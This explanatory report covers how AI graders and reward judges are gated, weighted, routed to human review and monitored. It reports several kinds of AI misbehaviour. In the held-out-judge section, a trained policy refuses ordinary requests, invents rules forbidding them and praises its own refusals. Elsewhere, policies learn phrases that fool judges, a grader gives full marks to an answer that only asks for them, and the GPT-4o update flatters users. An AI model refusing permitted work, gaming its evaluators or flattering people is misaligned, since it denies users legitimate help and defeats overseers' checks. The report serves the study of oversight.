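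At the final selection camp, accepting every high-confidence mark without a review flag would have passed 1,724 of 1,898 marks and left 174 for examiners to review. Only 87 of the accepted marks, or 5%, were off by more than one point. But Pathak and colleagues' other figures imply roughly 150 errors of this size in total, so more than half would have gone through and examiners would have found about 60.

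Raikote, Randl and colleagues (2027) did better with *CHiLLER*, a short-answer grader they built by fine-tuning a small open model on a data mining course. They compute the probability the model gives to each possible mark, rather than asking it how confident it is, and adjust these probabilities to match results on answers a teacher has graded. The system accepts the most likely mark if its probability is at least 50%. In a test on 180 answers, 12 of the system's marks were off by two or more.

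| Minimum confidence | Answers sent to the teacher | Large errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 19 | 8 of 12 |
| 50% | 29 | 9 of 12 |
| 60% | 53 | 11 of 12 |

Chow's rule can help choose among these rows. The first 19 reviews catch eight large errors, or one for every 2.4 reviews. Raising the minimum from 50% to 60% adds 24 reviews and catches two more large errors, so it makes sense only if catching one is worth more than 12 reviews (ignoring the small errors that a teacher would also fix).

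The test included only 12 large errors, so the true share that the 50% setting catches could be anywhere from about 47% to 91%. The test also saved less marking than it appears to, because training and calibrating the grader used the teacher's marks on 796 of the exam's 976 answers. Including the 29 reviews, the teacher marked about 85% of the exam. Some of this marking may be unavoidable, because calibrating the system on earlier years of the course made it overconfident on the new exam.

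Disagreement between repeated runs is another sign of doubt. In *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran one model three times on each of the hardest questions from handwritten calculus quizzes at the University of California, Irvine. If exactly one run gave full credit, they sent the answer to a person. This rule would not flag a mistake that all three runs made.

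### Bias and scatter

An AI grader's errors consist of bias, which is the average error, and scatter, which is the variation around that average. Over an exam with n questions, the total error from bias grows in proportion to n. If the scatter is independent between questions, its contribution typically grows only in proportion to √n, because many of the random errors cancel.

The chemistry exam shows the difference between random error and bias. When the AI marked the same answer again, its marks varied with a standard deviation of 0.25 points. If these errors were independent, the standard deviation of a total over 46 questions would be 0.25 × √46, or 1.7 points. The measured value was 1.9 points. The average bias was only −0.08 points per question, but over 46 questions it adds up to −3.7 points out of 60.

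This is why an AI can rank students well while giving them the wrong marks. AlGhamdi (2026), in *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System*, had the coding agent Claude Code mark a handwritten computer graphics exam in Arabic and English. On a sample of 20 papers, its totals correlated with AlGhamdi's at 0.97 but were on average 0.68 marks higher, on an exam marked out of 20.

A teacher could subtract 0.68 from every total without changing the ranking. This would remove the average bias but not the scatter, and about 95% of the corrected totals would fall within 1.3 marks of the teacher's. The same correction may not work for other papers. On a separate sample of 15, the agent's totals were too high by 1.18 marks in one session and 1.37 a week later, so subtracting 0.68 would have removed only about half the bias.

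The two sessions agreed closely, with an intraclass correlation of 0.96, where 1 is perfect, so marking the papers twice would not have exposed the bias. AlGhamdi, the only human grader, calculated the results after revising seven of the AI's grades and eleven of the human ones, so the original agreement was probably lower.

Clearer instructions can make an AI judge less biased. In the first round of the physics study, GPT-5.5 overmarked written explanations by an average of 13.3% of the available points. In the second round, Pathak and colleagues told it to check each page, note where it had found the evidence for each mark and follow more explicit rubrics for a few questions. The bias fell to 4.3%. One of the original rubrics gave half a point for a graph of the "correct shape" without describing the shape, and the AI had given it to curves that bent the wrong way.

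Some rules for combining marks add their own bias. Yu and colleagues mark each answer against a strict rubric and a flexible one, and keep the higher score. If the two scores had independent random errors of equal size, keeping the higher one would inflate the mark by a little over half a standard deviation on average. In their tests, the higher score still matched the assistants' marks better than either rubric's score did alone, perhaps because each rubric left out some valid solutions.

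Routing doesn't remove a constant bias, and it can make its effect less fair. Suppose an AI gives 0.1 marks too many on each of ten questions. Without routing, every student gains 1 mark and the ranking doesn't change. Now suppose the system sends a teacher two answers from a student with tidy handwriting and eight from a student with untidy handwriting. If the teacher marks accurately, the tidy student gains 0.8 marks and the untidy one gains 0.2. A designer should therefore correct any known bias before mixing AI marks with human ones.

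Confident errors are harder to catch, because a gate based on confidence cannot distinguish them from correct marks. Raikote and colleagues gave a poorly adapted version of their grader an answer that contained only a request for full marks. The grader awarded full marks with maximum confidence, so no confidence threshold would have sent the answer to the teacher.

The harm from an error also varies from student to student. A one-point error may not matter in the middle of a grade band, but near the pass mark it can decide whether a student passes. If a review costs $1 and a wrong mark costs $2, then under Chow's rule a review is worthwhile only when the chance of an error is above 50%. If the same mistake could fail a student and costs $100, the threshold is 1%. AlGhamdi concludes that the AI shouldn't replace the teacher for students near a grade boundary, and the Olympiad results support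 this. The AI picked the same final team of five as the examiners, but on the national exam it found only seven of their top ten.

### Calling a stronger judge during training

The second judge can also be another model. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) paired a fast reward model with the much slower DeepSeek-R1. The reward model estimates how much better one response is than another.

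A comparison can be uncertain for two reasons. The responses may be so close that people would disagree about them, and a stronger judge won't help much with that. A stronger judge may well do better if the responses are instead unlike anything in the reward model's training data. Xu and colleagues measure only this second kind of uncertainty, and send the comparison to DeepSeek-R1 when the uncertainty passes a threshold.

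They compared this with sending the same number of randomly chosen pairs to DeepSeek-R1. The table shows accuracy on RM-Bench, a test where a response's style is often misleading.

| Share of pairs sent to DeepSeek-R1 | Most unfamiliar pairs | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
| 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| All | 88.1% | 88.1% |

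DeepSeek-R1 took longer on the unfamiliar pairs, so an equal number of calls didn't take equal time. On RewardBench, an easier test, sending it the most unfamiliar 24.1% of pairs took 540 seconds, about the same as sending a random 42.5%. Accuracy was 90.6% with the unfamiliar pairs and 89.1% with the random ones. Routing by uncertainty gained 1.5 percentage points at equal time, compared with 2.4 at an equal number of calls.

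The gains in training were smaller. Xu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each method and tested it on Arena-Hard. After training with the reward model alone, Llama won 28.1% of comparisons. It won 29.8% when 18.3% of pairs were sent to DeepSeek-R1 because the reward model was uncertain about them, and 28.5% when 17.5% were sent at random. When about 6% were sent at random, it won only 26.5%, less than with the reward model alone. Better verdicts shouldn't make training worse, so some of these differences are probably noise.

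Another risk is that one mistake by the stronger judge can reverse an update when the two judges' verdicts are combined. A response's advantage is its average lead over the other responses to the same prompt. The reward model gives graded leads, but DeepSeek-R1 only picks a winner or declares a tie, and the method converts a win into a large fixed lead. Suppose that lead is 4.6, which corresponds to 99% confidence. If the reward model puts a response ahead of two others by 0.5 and 0.4, and DeepSeek-R1 wrongly prefers a fourth response to it, its advantage is (0.5 + 0.4 − 4.6) / 3, or about −1.2, instead of being positive. A smaller fixed lead would reduce this risk but would also give less weight to the judge that is usually right.

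### Combining human and AI ratings

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two ways to combine human and AI ratings of a model's outputs. Developers can have both people and AI rate every example, as in contributory scoring, or use a rule to choose who rates each one.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested a rule based on confidence. The task was to decide whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were factually accurate. An AI rater searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times. The rater's confidence was the share of valid judgments that agreed with the most common one. People recruited online rated the same 1,918 sentences, with about five or six ratings per sentence. The top row of the table follows from the other two.

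| Sentences | AI correct | Human majority correct |
|---|---|---|
| AI confidence above 0.62 (1,638) | 92% | 82% |
| AI confidence of 0.62 or below (280) | 60.5% | 71.3% |
| All (1,918) | 87.7% | 80.6% |

Using the AI's rating for sentences it was confident about and the human majority's rating for those it was unsure about raised accuracy to 89.3%, higher than either achieved alone. The AI was more accurate than people overall, but its accuracy fell much further than theirs on the sentences it was unsure about.

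Human review of the doubtful sentences cut the error rate by 10.8 percentage points. By Chow's rule, it was worthwhile if a mistake cost more than about nine times as much as a review. Each review used ratings from five or six people. On the high-confidence sentences, replacing the AI's rating with the human majority would have added errors. Jain and colleagues chose the 0.62 threshold because it gave some of the best results on these same sentences, so the gain might be a little smaller on new ones.

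They also tried giving the reviewers help from the AI. Showing its verdict and confidence made reviewers rely on it too much, but showing only search results and quotations raised the combined accuracy to 91.3%. Even that help stopped working as the reviewers gained practice.

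## Checking a gate or weight once it is in use

An audit before launch tests a judge on one sample of outputs. After launch, the outputs change and people may start to use the scores in ways the designer didn't plan, so someone has to keep checking the judge and how its scores are used. The table lists five checks in the order a designer would usually start them.

| Check | What it reveals | What it can miss |
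|---|---|---|
| Score fresh outputs against trusted labels | Whether the two error rates have changed | Small changes, if the sample is small |
| Compare the training reward with a held-out measure | Whether the policy is improving or only scoring better | Mistakes that both measures share |
| Track the share of cases near the threshold | A new mix of cases, or a policy that has learned where the line is | Errors far from the threshold |
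| Sample the cases that passed as well as those stopped | False passes, which rarely lead to complaints | Rare failures among very confident passes |
| Count appeals and reversals | False rejections | People who don't notice the decision or don't appeal |

Fresh labels measure a problem directly, but detecting a change takes a lot of them. Suppose the audit found 10 false passes among 200 bad outputs, or 5%, and a month later a new sample of 100 bad outputs also has 10. The observed rate has doubled, but the 95% interval for the change runs from about −2 to +12 percentage points, which includes no change. With 15 false passes in the new sample, the interval would be about +2 to +18, and the designer could be fairly sure the judge had got worse.

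In training, the held-out measure should never affect the reward. Gupta and Joshi describe a run that rewarded the policy for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. Within about 260 updates, the share of rewards that were correct fell from about 80% to 48%, while the training reward kept rising. The designer should also compare results problem by problem, because averages can hide losses. In another study of this kind of reward, three models together lost the ability to solve 21.6% of the problems and learned to solve only 0.7% more, although average accuracy stayed flat or rose. Another useful test is to reword the policy's outputs and score them again. When researchers did this after training a policy against a process reward model, 43% of the gain in reward disappeared.

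Tracking scores near the threshold requires no labels. If 10% of cases score within 0.05 below the threshold, an upward drift of 0.05 in all scores would push that 10% across it. A cluster of scores just on the passing side, with few just on the failing side, suggests that the policy or the users have learned how to pass.

It is important to sample the content a filter passes, because a precision figure like Meta's covers only the content that a platform acted on. Violations are rare in passed content, so it helps to label a larger share of the doubtful cases and correct for this when estimating the total. Suppose a filter passes 90,000 posts with very low scores for harm and 9,000 with scores just under the threshold. Reviewers label 500 from each group and find 1 violation in the first and 10 in the second. The estimate is 180 missed violations in each group, or 360 in total, though the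 figure for the first group is very rough because it rests on one post. Treating the 1,000 labels as a single random sample would give an estimate of 1,089, about three times as high.

Cases that a gate stops can be harder to check than cases it lets through. For example, a bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid the loan, unless it lends to a few such applicants anyway.

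Appeals reveal only some false rejections. If a gate stops 10,000 cases, 500 people appeal and reviewers correctly reverse 200 of the decisions, then at least 200 rejections were wrong. The total would be 4,000 if the people who didn't appeal had equally good cases. A rise in the share of appeals that succeed is a useful warning, but a fall in the number of appeals may only mean that people have given up.

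### Why a judge gets worse as the policy gets better

An unchanged judge can lose accuracy as the policy improves, because a better policy's mistakes are harder to spot. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 language models check one another's answers without an answer key. On maths problems, Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly weak model, but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Even if it accepted every correct answer from Qwen3-32B, its Youden's J on that model's answers would be only 0.17.

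The weaker models often contradicted themselves or made other surface mistakes, while the stronger ones tended to make an early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reason consistently from it. Suppose a judge catches 90% of surface mistakes but only 10% of early mistakes that a model reasons from consistently. If 70% of a policy's mistakes are surface mistakes, the judge catches 66% of all its mistakes. If only 10% are, it catches 18%.

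The user can then miss out on much of the policy's improvement. Suppose Llama got 50 answers in 100 wrong and Qwen3-32B got 20 wrong. With the catch rates above, a gate would let through 16 of Llama's wrong answers and about 17 of Qwen's. Zhou and colleagues found a milder version of this effect with GPT-4o as the judge. On fairly easy problems, filtering the answers cut the accuracy gap between a small Gemma model and a larger one from 10.3 points to 2.5.

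A bigger judge may not solve the problem. On answers from strong models, GPT-4o was only slightly more useful than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, and neither helped much. These judges also wrongly reject more answers on harder tasks, because they tend to work out their own answer and compare it with the one they are judging. On hard problems, 39.1% of the false rejections involved a mistake in the judge's own solution.

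Zhou and colleagues compared different models, not one model at different stages of training, so the drop from 68% to 17% doesn't show how fast a judge gets worse during a run. Gupta and Joshi treat the decline as a hypothesis for judges that have an answer key. But training gives a further reason to expect it, because the update discourages the mistakes the judge catches and leaves the ones it misses.

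Gupta and Joshi also review a study of medical rubrics that followed the judges through training. With a weak judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the response hadn't met grew from 39% to 65%. A strong judge showed no such trend. Yet judges who didn't see the rubric preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts, so the rubric seems to have been a poor description of a good answer. Checking more verdicts against the rubric would not have shown this, so the trusted labels have to include some judgments of the whole response.

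### When the held-out judge is fooled too

A held-out measure can also fail. In the experiment mentioned earlier, from *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), policies learned to fool gpt-oss-120b, the model used as ground truth. That model had labelled the training data for several smaller judges, which then supplied the rewards. Some of the smaller judges gave a score immediately and others reasoned first.

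On a fixed test set, judges that reasoned and judges that didn't had similar agreement with the held-out judge. The best reasoning judge scored 89.3 and the largest non-reasoning judge scored 87.8, where 100 is perfect agreement. But in training with non-reasoning judges, the training score climbed towards its maximum while the held-out judge's score eventually fell, so comparing the two scores would have exposed the problem. With the best reasoning judges, both scores rose.

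The researchers found out what had happened by reading about 100 outputs from one of these policies. The policy was refusing ordinary requests, inventing rules that forbade them and praising its own refusals. The held-out judge still gave these outputs high scores even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to target this behavior.

The trick probably carried over in part because the best reasoning judges had learned from the held-out judge's written reasoning. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges without that reasoning, the held-out judge gave the resulting policies low scores as usual. A held-out judge should therefore have as little in common with the training judge as possible. Even that may not be enough, because GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training, also gave the trick high scores on a public benchmark. Someone should also read a sample of outputs, especially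 after a sudden jump in scores. In this experiment, the held-out score rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 updates and then shot up.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished the release on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it could see something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions as a quick fix. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

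OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and changed how the model handled memory and newer data. Each change had looked good on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI hasn't published the weights, but invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 0.7 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' ratings favour the flattering one by 0.9 to 0.6. If users' ratings count for 25% of the reward, the candid answer wins by 0.675 to 0.60. If a second change with the same bias takes another 25%, the flattering answer wins by 0.70 to 0.65. Either change alone would have left the candid answer ahead. How well a weight limits the effect of a fault depends on everything else in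 the sum, so anyone who adds a term has to test the whole mixture again.

OpenAI's tests before launch didn't catch the new model's sycophancy. Automated evaluations generally looked good, and a small group of users seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released the update because of the positive user results. OpenAI measures such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, the same kind of signal it had just added to the reward, so the trial was a poor held-out measure of sycophancy.

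The launch decision itself worked like a weighted sum, in which good averages outweighed a few testers' doubts. OpenAI has since said it will treat behaviour problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the user trials look good. This turns the testers' judgment from a weight into a veto. Some false alarms will delay good updates, but a delay does much less harm than sending a harmful update to all of ChatGPT's users.

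A gate could have stopped the update only if it tested for sycophancy, because the update passed the evaluations OpenAI already had. The company also added sycophancy tests to its launch process. OpenAI's explanation of the cause is an early assessment, and the company published no experiment that removed the new reward signal to see whether the sycophancy went away.

### How a soft score hardens

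People may treat a score as a decision even when its designer meant it as advice. Suppose a machine and a human reviewer each get 90% of yes-or-no cases right, and their mistakes are independent. They should agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of cases. Now suppose the reviewer copies the machine's verdict in 80% of cases and thinks independently about the rest. Agreement rises to 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.82, or about 96%, but the reviewer corrects only 0.2 × 0.9 = 18% of the machine's mistakes. Someone who sees only the agreement rate could easily take it as proof that the machine is accurate.

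In the fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues, reviewers relied too much on the AI when they saw its verdict, so it may be safer to show them only the evidence. An organization can test its own reviewers by mixing in cases where it knows the AI's verdict is wrong and counting how many they correct. It can also hide the score on a random share of cases until the reviewer has decided.

The European Union's highest court faced the same question in a dispute over credit scores. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her. It gave her the score and described its method in general terms, but refused to reveal the factors and their weights, which it called trade secrets. It also argued that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

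The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect someone. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023, case C-634/21), the EU's Court of Justice held that the German credit agency SCHUFA was itself making such a decision when it produced a credit score, if a lender "draws strongly" on that score. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was low. The judges also worried about a gap in the law if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain the score, and the bank couldn't because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

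The legal commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the result depends on that factual finding about what banks do. Whether a score legally counts as a decision therefore depends on how people use it, whatever its designer calls it. A score that banks treat as one consideration among several might not count.

The ruling didn't ban credit scores. Such decisions are lawful if a contract requires them, a law with suitable safeguards authorizes them, or the person explicitly consents. The Court left the German court to decide whether German law provided a valid exception.

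Later developments have mostly made the EU duties more concrete. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) describes a February 2025 ruling, C-203/22, which requires companies to explain the procedure and principles they actually applied. A company that claims a trade secret must submit the claim to an authority or a court rather than refuse to answer. European guidelines also require human involvement to be more than "a token review", so a decision still falls under the rule if the reviewer approves every score.

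In August 2026, the Dutch privacy regulator fined Uber €825 million for automatically suspending drivers over suspected fraud or low ratings between 2018 and 2022 (Xinhua, *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations*, 2026). The regulator said a person should have reviewed the decisions first. Uber said it would appeal.

The rules now differ more between places. Rijo notes that the UK has allowed most significant automated decisions since February 2026, provided there are safeguards, and that California's new duties start in January 2027. EU rules may change too. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that member states agreed their position on a package of GDPR amendments in October 2026 and were about to negotiate the final text.

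### Signs that a judge needs a different role

A judgment should move from a weight to a gate when labelled samples repeatedly show serious failures getting high total scores because of strong results on other criteria, and when the judge's false-rejection rate on that criterion is low enough for a veto. If reviewers almost always follow an advisory score, it already works as a gate. The organization should then either treat it as one, with an appeal process and a threshold based on the harm its errors would cause, or change what reviewers see so that they decide for themselves.

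Replacing a gate with a weight makes sense when a large share of cases sits close to the threshold and successful appeals are rising. A gate gives opposite results to similar cases on either side of its threshold, which does little harm if there are few of them but matters more if they are, say, a third of all cases. A weight would treat them almost alike. Where the outcome can't come in degrees, as with an account suspension, cases near the threshold should go to a person. In training, a softer score may also be better if the gate gives every answer in a group the same reward, and does so for most groups.

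The trainer should remove a judge from the pipeline if the interval for its J on fresh outputs includes zero, or if the training reward keeps rising while the held-out measure falls. The trainer may have to remove it well before J reaches zero. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, judges with an accuracy of 81% or less made the policy worse than before training, while those at 92% or more improved it. Lowering the judge's weight does not undo whatever tricks the policy has learned, so the trainer should also go back to a version of the policy from before the training reward and the held-out measure diverged.

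Retraining the judge on the tricks can help. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge whose false passes fell from an average of 655 per training run to 42 after researchers trained it on the phrases that had fooled it. But when the researchers searched again, they found new phrases that got between 8.75% and 31% of bad answers through. A retrained judge therefore needs another audit before it goes back into use.
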